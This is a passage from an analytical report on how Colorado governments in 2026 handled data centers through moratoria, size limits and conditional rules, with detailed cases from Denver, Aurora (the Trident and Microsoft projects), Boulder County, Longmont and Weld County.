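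Kashmann answered that Denver was "no longer open for unregulated businesses" that threaten the community's health and welfare. His answer would reassure a company willing to follow strict rules, provided it knows when it will see them. For an investor, a pause that the city keeps extending is closer to a ban than to a delay with a firm end date. Larimer County has extended its pause twice, which gives Diorio's warning some support, and Denver may soon extend its own.

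A long pause can hurt developers who have already spent money on a project. *Fort Lupton advances pause on 5-megawatt-plus data-center applications* (2026), an article the NoCo Herald generated with AI from council records, describes one such case in Fort Lupton, a city northeast of Denver. A speaker's group had bought land there for a data center and made costly applications to United Power, the local electric cooperative. "90 days probably doesn't hurt us that much," the speaker told the council in October, but a longer pause would affect the group's deposits and its talks with data center companies. City staff replied that they were not trying to stop data centers and wanted guidance on where the centers should go and what applicants should submit.

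This objection is more concrete than the one about reputation. The group had already spent money under the existing rules, and a year's pause could make it lose some of it even if the city eventually allowed the project. A council could reduce the harm by exempting applicants who had reached a certain stage, but the exemption might also let through the project that worried residents most.

A moratorium probably hurts a city's reputation less now than it would have a year or two ago. Nearly 500 US towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers by October 2026, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), so developers have little reason to see Denver's vote as a sign of unusual hostility. But they can still build elsewhere. The Colorado Sun (2026) compared data center construction in the West to a balloon that bulges in one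 place when squeezed in another. A city that pauses may therefore permanently lose projects to a neighboring county without rules.

### A pause that leaves the disputed building alone

Residents of Elyria-Swansea have a different complaint, which is that the building they opposed is exempt even though they did most to persuade Denver to act. In August, with construction nearly complete, Espino said the working group felt like a "dog and pony show." He suspected that the city wanted to ease the pressure, do nothing about CoreSite's existing building and then receive recommendations it was free to ignore.

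He is right that the recommendations do not bind the council, and that the moratorium gives his neighbors little protection from the 14 generators already in place, although the state permit limits how long the generators can run. The neighbors may gain a say over the other two buildings. CoreSite would need permits for both under whatever rules exist when it applies, perhaps in the 2030s. If those rules require a hearing, residents will have bargaining power they lacked the first time.

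Action Network's campaign letter to the council, *Ensure the Data Center Moratorium Protects the People*, argues that the pause "only matters" if the city uses the year to pass a strong, enforceable ordinance. On the night of the vote, Espino likewise told Denver7 that the real fight would be over what came next.

### Other pauses in Colorado

Denver was neither the first place in Colorado to pause nor the strictest. The table lists other moratoria from 2026. A dash means the local reports give no minimum size or vote.

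| Place | Adopted | Length | Minimum size | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larimer County | January 27 | To February 25, 2027, after extensions | — | 3–0 for the February extension |
| Jefferson County | May 19 | Ten months, to March 2027 | — | — |
| Grand County | June 9 | To June 2027 | — | — |
| Archuleta County | June 16 | Six months | — | Unanimous |
| Broomfield | July | 18 months | 10 MW | — |
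| Monument | By August 10 | Six months | — | — |
| Woodland Park | By August 10 | 18 months | — | — |
| Lochbuie | By August 10 | Five years | — | — |
| Rio Grande County | August 5 | One year | — | Unanimous |
| Berthoud | September 22 | One year | — | 5–2 |
| Fort Lupton | October 20, first reading only | Up to one year | 5 MW | — |

Fort Lupton's ordinance needed a second vote before it could take effect. It would cover expansions as well as new data centers, and staff wanted the full year partly so the city could respond to any law the legislature passes in 2027. In Berthoud, a town north of Longmont, two trustees voted against the pause (Heltzell, 2026, *Berthoud OKs 1-year pause on data-center applications*). Two smaller mountain towns, Alma and Paonia, had adopted pauses of two years and one year, respectively, by September, McHugh reports. Aurora adopted a pause in November.

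The Colorado Municipal League's count of at least 18 cities and towns leaves out counties. Wilson notes that two of the places that have paused, Woodland Park and Monument, are in conservative counties. Monument is in El Paso County, which credits its equipment tax to every business, so support for low business taxes evidently does not rule out support for a pause.

Many of these governments acted before anyone had proposed a data center. Larimer County had received no application for a specific site when it asked residents for comments in April, according to its *Proposed data center regulation feedback needed* (2026). A pause disrupts little in such places and avoids Denver's problem of having to exempt a building already under way. Denver7's *Jefferson County imposes temporary moratorium on development of new data centers* reports that Jefferson County commissioners wanted to study the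 water supply and the wildfire risk where houses meet forest.

The rural counties had other reasons. Grand County, in the mountains west of Denver, wanted to coordinate its data center rules with other energy regulations, according to Sky Hi News' *Board of County Commissioners bans construction of data centers until June 2027* (2026). The county planned to use its "1041" powers, named after a 1974 state law that lets counties regulate certain large projects. Chaney's *Moratorium on data centers approved by Archuleta County Board* (2026) reports that Archuleta County, on the New Mexico border, approved its pause the same day a commissioner raised the subject at a work session.

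A pause can be combined with a ban. Rio Grande County, in the San Luis Valley, adopted a one-year moratorium so that staff could work on its land use code, and at the same meeting the commissioners passed a resolution prohibiting hyperscale data centers. *Rio Grande commissioners say no for now to data centers* (Woods, 2026) reports that the moratorium was broad because the code had no language on data centers. In effect, the commissioners had already rejected the largest projects and were using the year to decide about the rest.

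Lochbuie's five-year moratorium is also hard to explain as time for drafting. Mayor Jamie Jeffrey said in July that the town wanted to give all residents a chance to be heard. But in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*, Jeffrey (2026) argues mainly that a single large data center can use as much water as the whole town. That is an argument against having such a data center at all, and another year of study would not weaken it. A five-year moratorium is in practice a temporary ban, and the council should have to defend it as one.

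### What the polls measure

About 70 percent of Americans oppose data center construction in their town, according to a Gallup poll that Wilson cited in August. Respondents worried about energy and water use, which they feared would raise their utility bills, and about diesel exhaust and noise. Gallup usually polls random samples of adults, so the result should not depend much on who felt strongly enough to answer. But the result concerns local construction, and people may be more willing to accept data centers elsewhere.

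A survey in Larimer County produced a more lopsided result, with 94 percent of respondents opposing new data centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation describes the survey as a poll, but it appears to be the questionnaire that the county put online for public comment until June 12. Anyone could fill it in, and opponents of data centers had more reason to do so. The figure is good evidence that many engaged residents object, but it cannot show what share of the county's population does.

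Neither figure measures support for a moratorium. Someone who opposes a data center nearby might want a pause, a ban or strict conditions, and the speakers at Denver's hearing included people who would have been satisfied with very different outcomes. The worries Gallup recorded are mostly about bills, water, exhaust and noise, so some opponents might change their minds if a city wrote rules that dealt with those problems.

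## How Aurora moved from refusing a moratorium to adopting one

Aurora's city council refused to pause new data centers in August 2026 and again in October, then adopted a moratorium on November 23. The city's most disputed project, two large buildings called Trident, was still under city review, whereas CoreSite's building was already under construction when Denver acted. Trident's opponents therefore had a realistic chance of stopping it.

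| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Amy Wiles's resolution, with a pause | Failed 6–5, the mayor breaking a tie |
| August 10 | Curtis Gardner's resolution, rules without a pause | Passed 7–4 |
| October 15–19 | Special meeting on a moratorium | Mayor called it, then canceled it |
| October 26 | Moratorium | Failed |
| November 9 | Moratorium | Failed |
| November 9 | Ban on tax incentives for data centers | Advanced |
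| November 23 | Moratorium through September 2027 | Passed |

### Two resolutions on August 10

At a town hall meeting in June, the city said it had nine existing data centers and five more in development. Council member Amy Wiles proposed that the city stop taking new applications while it wrote rules for future data centers. Council member Curtis Gardner proposed writing the rules without a pause.

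The ten council members split evenly on Wiles's resolution. Sentinel Colorado reports that Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Gardner, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson opposed it, and that Mayor Mike Coffman broke the tie by joining them. So the other five, Alison Coombs, Gianina Horton, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina and Wiles, voted for it. Gardner's resolution passed 7–4, with Coombs, Jackson, Medina and Wiles opposed, so Horton must have supported both.

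Accounts differ on how long Wiles's pause would have lasted. The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* and Denver7 both describe a six-month moratorium. Sentinel Colorado reports that her pause was indefinite and that a separate plan for a six-month moratorium came off the agenda at the start of the meeting. The Sentinel's version is probably right, because it explains where the six-month figure came from and fits Coffman's stated reason for his vote, that Gardner's resolution had a 30-day timeline.

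Gardner's resolution called for two rules. One would prohibit evaporative cooling, which can use a lot of water. The other would require setbacks and landscape buffers around data centers in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. City Manager Jason Batchelor had 35 days to propose the details and could recommend other rules. None of the rules would apply to projects already in the development process.

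The August vote therefore ordered a ban on evaporative cooling but did not put one into the city code. The Center Square reports that the council was due to vote on the ban itself later that month. It is unclear whether the ban ever took effect. The Sentinel reports that Wiles's resolution also prohibited closed-loop cooling, which is almost certainly an error for evaporative cooling, since the council was encouraging closed-loop systems as the alternative.

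### Wiles's case and Gardner's

Wiles told The Center Square that a moratorium would give the council time to research best practices, listen to residents and "make educated decisions." She wanted data centers to require special or conditional use permits and larger setbacks from neighborhoods. She also wanted operators to report their energy and water use, and supported a cost-benefit analysis comparing what a data center brings the city with the water, energy and infrastructure it needs. She argued that Aurora has plenty of industrial and warehouse land, so nobody has to build a data center beside houses.

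She presented all this as a way to attract responsible businesses. At the August meeting, she said it was reasonable to expect data centers to be "good community partners," according to Sentinel Colorado.

Gardner replied that the city could protect residents and let businesses keep operating in the meantime. He said he looked forward to "appropriate safeguards, both for residents and businesses." Other opponents of the pause did not want to drive away an industry that, by Batchelor's count, had brought the city more than $24 million in revenue.

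Gardner could also point out that Aurora, unlike Denver, already limited data centers to industrial, airport and mixed-use office-industrial districts. In some other mixed-use zones, a developer needed a conditional use permit, which requires public hearings and gives the council the final decision. Aurora also had a guide for large water users, and its noise limits applied to data centers as to other businesses. With those rules in place, the risk of a few more months without a pause may have looked small.

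But neither resolution could have done much about some of the worries residents brought to the meeting. Arvin Martinez told Denver7 that a new facility would take "what little water we have" and raise electricity bills for people who already struggle to pay them. The city controls its own water service and land use, but it has no authority over energy, which is a matter for Xcel and the Public Utilities Commission.

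The main weakness in Gardner's plan was its timetable. The city manager's 35 days ran out in mid-September. By late August, Batchelor expected a final vote in late September or early October, and in December the council was still debating how far data centers should be from homes. If the city can write rules in a month, a pause is less of a burden on developers, but going without one is also less of a risk to residents. Once the work stretched to four months, Wiles had the better argument, because developers could keep applying under the old rules.

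### The Trident project

Trident was a proposal by Vantage Data Centers, a company that leases whole data centers or large parts of them to other businesses. The 108-acre site is at 23001 East 48th Avenue, in northeast Aurora's Windler development, near the Green Valley Ranch neighborhood. Vantage planned two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet, according to Baxtel's *Vantage* page. That is roughly three and a half times the size of Flexential's building in Parker. The directory lists 2028 as the planned year for the first building and shows the site plan still in city review in October 2026.

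This part of the city already had data centers. Baxtel lists one from 2001 less than three miles from the Trident site, and the QTS campus is less than four miles away. Trident's opponents saw it as different because it would be so close to their homes.

Angry residents addressed the council in late September. One speaker told the members that they too would retire one day, adding, "I certainly hope you're not betrayed by developers and government officials" (Harford, *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*, 2026). The word "betrayed" suggests that the speaker had settled in the area without expecting a data center nearby.

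Opponents formed a nonprofit called Join Unite. Gary Zimmerman, one of the most vocal opponents, uses AI and does not object to data centers in principle, but he wants them far from houses and hospitals because of pollution and noise. "Distance is what protects us," he said in The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026). His demand is narrower than a ban, and Wiles's plan to steer data centers toward industrial land would have met much of it.

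### Why Coffman changed sides

On October 5, about a week after residents confronted the council, Coffman said he would try to halt Trident "regardless of the litigation risk" (Harford, *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*, 2026). In August he had favored Gardner's plan because of its short timeline. By mid-October he wanted a moratorium with no end date, even though the lack of an end date had apparently put him off Wiles's version.

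The public backlash against Trident is the best explanation for the change. In August the council was debating data centers in general, and Coffman voted against Wiles's resolution even though public commenters supported her broader rules. By October there was a specific site whose neighbors were organized. Coffman had also closed the August meeting by reminding the council that the public must be involved in these decisions, which left him some room to respond to the backlash.

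The August resolutions had mostly avoided the litigation problem he mentioned. Gardner's rules exempted projects already in development, and Wiles's pause covered only new applications, so neither would have stopped Trident if Vantage had applied before August 10. Halting Trident meant interfering with an application that the city was already reviewing, and Vantage could have sued. Coffman evidently thought that risk worth taking. A council member who supported stricter rules for future projects might still have refused to risk a lawsuit over this one.

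### October's failed attempts

By October 15 the mayor had called a special meeting to reconsider a moratorium (Harford, *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium*, 2026). The Sentinel's editorial board wrote the same day that the city needed "vetted, site-specific evidence" to separate real hazards from speculation (Sentinel Colorado, *Only facts and details can solve Aurora's data center dilemma*, 2026). That standard is sensible, and easier to apply to Trident, which had a site plan, than to rules for the whole city. But gathering such evidence takes time, which is why Wiles wanted a pause.

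Coffman canceled the special meeting on October 19 because he did not have enough support. "Without their votes, the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely," he said (Harford, *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*, 2026).

Three days later, Trident's developer asked the city to hold off on both new rules and a moratorium while it looked for another site, according to Harford's *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* (2026). One reply, apparently Coffman's, rejected any delay and called for rules to ensure that "we never have another Trident situation again."

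Vantage clearly stood to gain from a delay, but its request was not unreasonable. Moving Trident elsewhere in Aurora would probably have required a new application, which a moratorium on new applications would have blocked. The company might then have been left with only its pending plan for the site everyone wanted it to leave. The neighbors, however, had no guarantee that Vantage would move if the city waited.

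On October 26 the council rejected the moratorium, and residents shouted "shame." "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," Zimmerman told the members, while his neighbors cheered (Harford, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*, 2026).

The result is surprising because five members had supported a pause in August, and with Coffman they would have had six of the eleven votes. It is unclear whether at least one of the five was absent or no longer supported a pause, or whether the October measure needed more than a simple majority. The measure was also tied to Trident in a way that the August resolution had not been, so someone who voted for Wiles's pause could consistently have opposed this one.

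By November 6 Coffman was pursuing another moratorium, while others at city hall were calling for new regulations and an end to tax breaks. Although Vantage had been searching for a new site, Mark Freeman, speaking for the company, said that it had not decided to relocate Trident (Harford, *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*, 2026). Three days later the moratorium failed again.

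### The ban on tax incentives

On the same night, November 9, the council advanced a ban on tax incentives for data centers. Coombs objected that members already vote on each incentive, so a majority could reject any it disliked (Harford, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*, 2026).

She had voted in August for the pause and against Gardner's milder rules, so her objection did not come from sympathy for the industry. The objection is correct, though limited, because the ban would give the council no power it lacks and a later council could repeal it to grant an incentive. A ban could also make a moratorium harder to pass if it let members tell residents they had acted against data centers, even though it had stopped none.

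A standing ban on tax breaks still has some use, because companies know before they choose a site that they should not count on one, and the council doesn't have to negotiate with each company. It also makes a future incentive harder to pass quietly, because the council would have to repeal or amend the ban first. That might matter in a case like Douglas County's, where Flexential's rebate was on the consent agenda until a commissioner moved it.

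Douglas County Commissioner George Teal promised tax relief to any business that applied, including data centers, while Aurora's proposal would deny relief specifically to data centers. However, the taxes were different. Douglas County returned its yearly tax on equipment, while Coombs was talking about sales and use tax.

The November 9 vote moved the ban forward, but it is unclear whether the council has since given it final approval. Until it does, the council can still grant incentives one at a time.

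### What the council adopted on November 23

By November 18 the council faced two related measures, a new moratorium and a rule about relocating Trident (Sentinel Colorado, *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote*, 2026). The relocation rule may have been meant to avoid the problem Vantage raised in October, but its terms are unclear, and events soon made it less important.

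The moratorium passed five days later and runs for about ten months, through September 2027. Denver's expires roughly four months earlier. "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed," Coffman said, according to Harford.

Coffman is the only person who clearly changed sides between August and November. If all five August supporters voted yes on November 23, his support would have been enough for a simple majority without any other August opponent switching. But the failures on October 26 and November 9 suggest that something else changed in the last two weeks.

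The end date probably helped the moratorium pass. In October Coffman was asking for an indefinite one, but under the version that passed, developers know when they can expect to apply again. Vantage's retreat may also have helped. The Denver Focal reports that the city learned on the night of the vote that the company had withdrawn its plans, although some neighbors already believed it had agreed to move. With Trident withdrawn or expected to leave, council members could vote for a pause without much fear that Vantage would sue over it.

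Vantage gave up the site because of concerns about the nearby neighborhoods, according to Harford's *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026). It had been looking for another site since October, after the protests but before any moratorium had passed, so organized opposition and the threat of new rules probably influenced the decision more than the moratorium itself. The withdrawal may not mean that Vantage is leaving Aurora, since Baxtel lists another Vantage entry, marked as an expansion, about half a mile from the Trident site.

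The Denver Focal describes the moratorium as covering most new projects in most of the city, which implies that some places or some kinds of data center are exempt, but it is unclear which. The first exemption neighbors noticed was for an application already under review.

### Microsoft's application

Microsoft wants to build a data center near East 56th Avenue and the E-470 toll road, close to the neighborhoods that had fought Trident. City documents show it applied in October and revised the application on November 20. The city set the review cycle to start on November 23, hours before the council voted, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026).

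Tara Miller, a member of Join Unite, said residents had been excited about Vantage's decision and the coming moratorium. "It took the stress off us," said another member, Dan Bergander, but residents then learned about Microsoft.

The timing suggests a rush to beat the deadline, but the evidence is mixed. Microsoft owns the land and filed a plan to subdivide it in October, so it was already planning the project before the last week of November. But it applied in a month when the mayor was openly seeking a moratorium, and the late revision may have been meant to get the review started in time. Either way, the August decision mattered, because a pause on new applications would have kept Microsoft's out if it had still been in force in October.

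The Denver Focal reported the project's size as about 385,000 square feet in November and 1.5 million in December. The second figure is almost four times the first, so the first may describe one building and the second a campus of about four. Bergander asked the city for a "Reader's Digest version" of the site plan so residents would know whether this was only the first of several buildings.

On December 7, the council was due to consider the rule most likely to matter for such a site. It would prohibit data centers within 750 feet of land zoned residential and require a conditional use permit for those between 750 feet and half a mile away. Wiles, who called it a good compromise, wanted to measure from the zoning boundary rather than the nearest existing house. Otherwise, a company could build on an empty edge of the city and a homebuilder could later put houses much closer than the rule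 was meant to allow.

Zimmerman says that Microsoft's site is across the street from residential land. If he is right, the new setback would rule out at least part of the site for later applicants. Microsoft may be exempt because it applied first, just as projects already in development would have been exempt from Gardner's rules in August. Wiles said the situation felt "like history is repeating itself." She hoped to find Microsoft land a little farther from the Windler neighborhood but did not sound confident that the city could force a change.

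## The case for banning large data centers in Boulder County and Longmont

Boulder County's commissioners adopted a moratorium on data centers on June 2, 2026, though they were already interested in prohibiting them outright. On November 10 they replaced the moratorium with a permanent limit. Longmont, a city in the same county, acted without a moratorium. Its council voted in June to ban the largest data centers and allow smaller ones under conditions.

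### From a six-month pause to a 50 kW limit

Boulder County's planning staff briefed the commissioners at a work session on May 26. A week later, the commissioners voted unanimously to stop considering data center applications for up to six months. The moratorium also covered detention centers because the land use code defined neither use, according to Boulder County's *Data Centers and Detention Centers* (2026). Residents could comment on the moratorium at a hearing on July 2, a month after it took effect.

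By October staff had written two drafts, both of which limited data centers to 75 kW. They differed mainly in how they put the limit into the code. Option 1 made data centers an industrial use that the county could approve in the Light Industrial and General Industrial zoning districts after a special review. Option 2 added a definition of data centers and amended the definition of general industrial use to exclude any above 75 kW.

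The commissioners adopted rules very close to option 1 but lowered the limit by a third, to 50 kW, according to Boulder County's project web page, *DC-26-0003* (2026). It is unclear why they lowered it. The vote, which was unanimous according to BizWest's *Boulder County OKs new data-center regs* (2026), ended the moratorium about three weeks early. The county accepted written comments until November 9 and live comments at the hearing, but it is unclear whether anyone spoke against the limit.

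Even a data center under 50 kW needs a Limited Impact Special Review, in which the county examines each proposal individually. Boulder County's *Community Planning & Permitting Events and Public Meetings Calendar* lists a hearing under the same process for a fire district's underground water tank. The rules apply only to the unincorporated county, made up of rural, mountain and plains communities.

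### How much power 50 kW is

The limit applies to what the county calls "IT energy," the power that the computers draw. It excludes cooling, so a 50 kW data center with a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 would draw about 65 kW from the grid. At 22.5 MW, Flexential's Parker building is 450 times the limit.

On the project page, the county describes the 75 kW in the drafts as "equivalent to the average daily energy use of 2.5 homes." This is almost certainly a mistake. A kilowatt measures how fast a building uses electricity, while a kilowatt-hour (kWh) measures how much it has used. Computers that draw 75 kW all day use 75 × 24 = 1,800 kWh, as much as 60 homes if each uses 30 kWh a day.

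Dividing 75 by 30 gives the county's figure, but this treats an hour of the data center's electricity as a whole day's. If a home uses 30 kWh a day, the adopted limit of 50 kW equals the use of about 40 homes, somewhat fewer than the Federation of American Scientists' ratio gives.

The error does not change the rule, which sets the limit in kilowatts. It probably did not cause the cut to 50 kW, since anyone who believed that 75 kW would supply only two or three homes had less reason to lower the limit. But it could mislead residents about what the county allows, because a 50 kW data center uses as much electricity as a small subdivision, even though it is tiny for the industry.

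### The commissioners' reasons

Commissioner Claire Levy supported changing the code because it did not define data centers, and she feared that "the county would be forced to allow these uses despite unacceptable impacts." Marta Loachamin was concerned about natural resources and the climate, and thought the county might need a prohibition "so this use isn't left up to future interpretation." Ashley Stolzmann listed concerns about roads, noise, electricity, water and public safety. All three were talking about data centers and detention centers together, so it is hard to know which concerns mattered most for data centers.

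A ruling in Longmont a year earlier shows that Levy's fear was reasonable. In January 2025 an applicant asked the city's planners to treat data centers as light industry, a use the code already allowed in some districts. Jones-Meyer (2025), in *Written Land Development Code Interpretation 2025-004*, noted that the American Planning Association and the Urban Land Institute had found that data centers do not fit many definitions of light industry. Data centers use more electricity and water, make more noise and employ few people for their size. Both organizations recommended that cities define data centers separately.

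Jones-Meyer still concluded that a data center in an existing building could count as light industry if it met the city's standards, because the code's definition of light industry included research and development facilities. The planning director would apply the existing standards to a new building, but Jones-Meyer warned that they might be insufficient. The Town of Alma (2026) found a similar ambiguity in its own code and gave it as a reason for its moratorium.

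### Longmont's two limits

Longmont council member Matthew Popkin proposed a ban on hyperscale data centers in April 2026, and the council passed it 6–1 on June 9. No one had yet proposed building such a data center there, according to a radio interview with him, *Why Longmont leaders said no to massive data centers in town* (Turner and Paterson, 2026). Popkin told Denver7 that he wanted the city to "get ahead of that" and decide which data centers made sense for it (*Longmont bans hyperscale data centers amid concerns about energy and water use*).

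The City of Longmont's *Development Code Updates* describes the ordinance as banning data centers with a projected or contracted peak demand of 100 MW or more. The definition includes "phased load expansion," so a company cannot open a 60 MW data center and later expand it past the limit.

Denver7 reports another test, giving the cap as 5 percent of the region's grid capacity or 100 MW, whichever is lower. KUNC, a public radio station, puts the 5 percent at about 70 MW, which implies a total of about 1,400 MW. Longmont's own demand is far smaller. Darrell Hahn, the city's electric utilities director, said in Denver7's *Longmont considers ban on hyperscale data centers* that 100 MW is about half the city's peak on a hot summer day. That puts the peak at about 200 MW, and 5 percent of it at only about 10 MW.

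If KUNC's figure is right, the real limit is 70 MW. The 100 MW limit would apply only if the region's capacity rose above 2,000 MW. On the city's page, the standards for smaller data centers apply to anything under 100 MW, with no mention of the 5 percent test. That description comes from the council's May instructions to staff, so the council may have added the percentage later. A developer planning an 80 MW data center would need to check the ordinance itself.

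Either limit would still allow a very large customer. A data center just under 70 MW could raise Longmont's summer peak demand by about a third.

### Why owning the utility helps

Longmont owns its electric utility. Popkin argued that this gives the council unusual leverage, according to Citizen Portal's *Longmont council directs staff to draft ban on hyperscale data centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the April 28 meeting. A data center in Longmont must get its electricity from the same city that zones its land. The city can find out how much power a company wants before construction and check the meter afterward. In May the council passed a motion to have the utility verify data centers' usage, according to Govly's *City Council Regular Session* (2026), another meeting summary.

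Counties often lack this leverage. Larimer County, which is drafting permanent data center rules, owns no power or water utilities and does not set their rates. It is trying to regulate data centers' power and water use through its land use code instead, with what it calls "creative requirements" (Larimer County, 2026).

Because Longmont controls its utility, opponents can also argue that the ban is unnecessary. Hahn said that a project would not go forward if the city could not meet its power needs, or if it broke the noise rules or used too much water. A developer would also generally pay for the infrastructure it needed. With those safeguards, the city could probably have turned down a 100 MW data center without a new ordinance. But the ban settles the question before a company spends money on a site, and it leaves less to the judgment of whoever runs the utility.

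### What Longmont still allows

Companies can still build smaller data centers, including colocation, enterprise and edge sites, in Longmont's Primary Employment zones. The city also allows public facilities, such as those that support emergency services. The ordinance calls for standards on energy efficiency, cooling, noise and lighting. It also limits water consumption to the rights already allocated to the property's existing uses. Popkin said the city already has smaller data centers that support hospitals and emergency services, and that others are welcome if they serve the community without straining its resources.

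Longmont could therefore approve a building the size of Flexential's if it met those standards, but Boulder County would have to refuse the same building on industrial land just outside the city limits.

Council member Diane Crist, who cast the only vote against the ordinance, called it "half-baked" and wanted to postpone the vote until the council had more specific information about the resources data centers use. According to Citizen Portal, the city attorney and city manager had advised the council in April to work out the concepts before putting detailed standards into law. The council also asked its planning, water and sustainability boards and the local economic development partnership for advice. It passed the ordinance six weeks later. Crist's criticism seems fair for the detailed standards, which need technical work, but less so for the ban, because the council already knew that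 a 100 MW data center would use half as much power as the whole city does at its peak.

### Why make the limit permanent

A pause makes sense when a government needs time to learn something that could change its decision. Denver's working group, for instance, may find ways to make generators quieter or cleaner. But if a council has already decided that data centers above a certain size are too big for the local grid, another year of study is unlikely to change its mind. It might as well adopt that size limit and let companies look elsewhere.

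Boulder County's limit also has the advantage of being permanent, while Denver's moratorium expires in May 2027. Anyone who wants a larger data center in the county must persuade the board to change the code.

Developers may also prefer a fixed limit, because they can find out before buying land that Boulder County doesn't allow large data centers. The group that bought land in Fort Lupton before the city considered a pause could not know whether it would eventually be able to build.

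The best time to set a limit is probably before anyone applies. Longmont had no hyperscale proposal to exempt and no developer likely to sue over one. Aurora's mayor, by contrast, had to consider the risk of a lawsuit over Trident.

### Whether 50 kW is the right limit

These arguments support having a limit, but they do not show that it should be as low as Boulder County's. Larimer County, the next county north, proposes to ban data centers of 30 MW or more, according to The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026). The draft divides smaller ones into three tiers: under 1 MW, 1 to under 10 MW, and 10 to under 30 MW. The county commissioners are due to hold a hearing on January 11, 2027.

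| Rule | Power | Compared with Boulder County's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Boulder County's limit | 50 kW | — |
| Top of Larimer County's smallest tier (draft) | 1 MW | 20 times |
| Larimer County's ban (draft) | 30 MW | 600 times |
| Longmont's 5 percent test | About 70 MW | 1,400 times |
| Longmont's fixed limit | 100 MW | 2,000 times |

Longmont's limit is clearly connected to the grid. Boulder County's 50 kW limit is harder to justify, because a 1 MW data center on industrial land would do little of the damage that worried the commissioners. The county could have required a special review for data centers of that size and rejected any in a bad location. But the commissioners' remarks suggest that they did not want data centers in the unincorporated county. If so, the 50 kW limit makes sense, because it keeps out all but very small facilities.

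A limit this low could also cover server rooms that people don't usually think of as data centers. Alma's moratorium applies only at 250 kW and above, and it exempts servers that only support another business on the site. It is unclear whether Boulder County makes a similar exception.

### Projects with low water use

A size limit stops efficient projects along with wasteful ones. Boulder County would reject a data center whose computers drew more than 50 kW, even if closed-loop cooling kept its water use low. Aurora's council tried to regulate water use directly by calling for a ban on evaporative cooling, and Longmont's water standard does something similar for data centers below its cap.

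The objection is persuasive against a limit meant mainly to save water, but weaker against Longmont's cap, since a data center can exceed the grid's capacity without using much water. Closed-loop cooling needs somewhat more electricity. It also doesn't make the site smaller, and size worried Longmont resident Diana Chavez, who told Denver7 that large data centers take "acres and acres of land."

For projects between these sizes, rules on water, noise and emissions seem fairer than a ban. A company that can meet them gets a chance to build, and residents get protection from the problems they complained about. But someone has to check compliance for as long as the data center operates, whereas a county can enforce a ban by refusing a permit.

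### Whether construction moves elsewhere

A ban may also move a data center rather than prevent it. The company could choose a city inside Boulder County, a neighboring county with looser rules or another state. Stolzmann's concerns about local noise and traffic would still be a good reason to refuse the project, because residents near the rejected site would avoid both. Loachamin's concern about the climate would no longer be a good reason, because the data center would cause emissions wherever it went, and they could be higher if the new site used dirtier electricity.

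There is little evidence yet that either rule has moved a project. Longmont had no hyperscale proposal. Boulder County's limit covers mostly rural and mountain land, and the staff drafts would have restricted data centers to industrial zones anyway. Large developers may therefore never have had many suitable sites there.

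## The case for allowing data centers under conditions in Weld County and Colorado Springs

In April 2026, commissioners in Weld County, directly east of Boulder County, decided to allow data centers on industrial land if they meet rules on water, electricity and noise. The county set no limit on how much power a data center may draw. In September, the commissioners approved one that could become the largest in Colorado. Colorado Springs published its own conditions in August, two months after city staff approved a 50 MW project there.

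### What Weld County's ordinance requires

Weld County's code already covered warehouses, outdoor storage and oil and gas services in industrial zones, but it did not mention data centers. The permissive first draft of the new rules would have allowed staff to approve a data center in any industrial zone, and the commissioners to allow one on farmland after a special review. Residents raised concerns for several weeks, and the commissioners postponed the final vote from late February to April 6, according to Weld County (2026).

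More than 25 people spoke over about three hours on April 6. Yellow Scene's *Weld County Adds Data Centers to County Code During Drought* reports that most of the county was in severe or extreme drought that week. Several speakers asked the board to wait. North Forty News' *Weld County Approves Data Center Code Update* reports that Garrett Helzer of Windsor warned that data centers "can drink a river dry." The board made the draft of Ordinance 2026-01 stricter, then passed it 4–1.

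| Zone | Review | Public hearing |
|---|---|---|
| I-1 (light industrial) | Use by special review | Yes, before the planning commission and the county commissioners |
| I-2 and I-3 (medium and heavy industrial) | Site plan review by staff | Not required |
| Agricultural | Data centers prohibited | — |

Because of the postponement, the residents who had asked for more time got a hearing on the first site to come under the rules, near Windsor. The site is in the I-1 zone, so under the February draft it would have needed only staff approval. The outcome was not the one most of those residents wanted.

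Every applicant must submit proof of water and a "will serve" letter from the electricity provider. Data centers must obey the county's ordinary noise limits and also stay within 65 decibels at the property line on the C scale, which gives more weight to low-pitched hum than the usual A scale.

Weld County's *Ordinance #2026-01* (2026) defines a data center as having "no limitation on its peak electrical load." Its 50 MW limit applies only to backup power, which must total less than that to count as part of the data center. A company that wanted enough generators to back up a much larger load would presumably need separate approval for them, so the limit may still indirectly restrain the biggest projects.

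### Why one commissioner voted no

Commissioner Scott James cast the only vote against the ordinance, although he has called data centers "critical infrastructure." He wanted to require all data centers to use cooling systems that need far less water, according to KUNC's *Weld County is embracing the AI data center boom* (2026). The county's planning director, David Eisenbraun, told Yellow Scene that staff had advised against naming a technology because data centers are changing quickly.

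The county could have met both concerns by limiting how much water a data center uses and letting the company choose the cooling method. As passed, the ordinance requires applicants to prove they have water, but a company with a large enough supply could still choose evaporative cooling. In the I-1 zone, the commissioners can prevent this by adding a condition to the permit. They would not review a data center in a heavier industrial zone, so James's objection applies mainly there.

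### Building before the permit

Global AI, a New York company, bought 438 acres near Windsor in late 2025 for about $15.6 million. The land has eight buildings that belonged to Kodak and later to Carestream Health, a medical imaging company. Global AI applied for a data center permit in late April, soon after the ordinance took effect.

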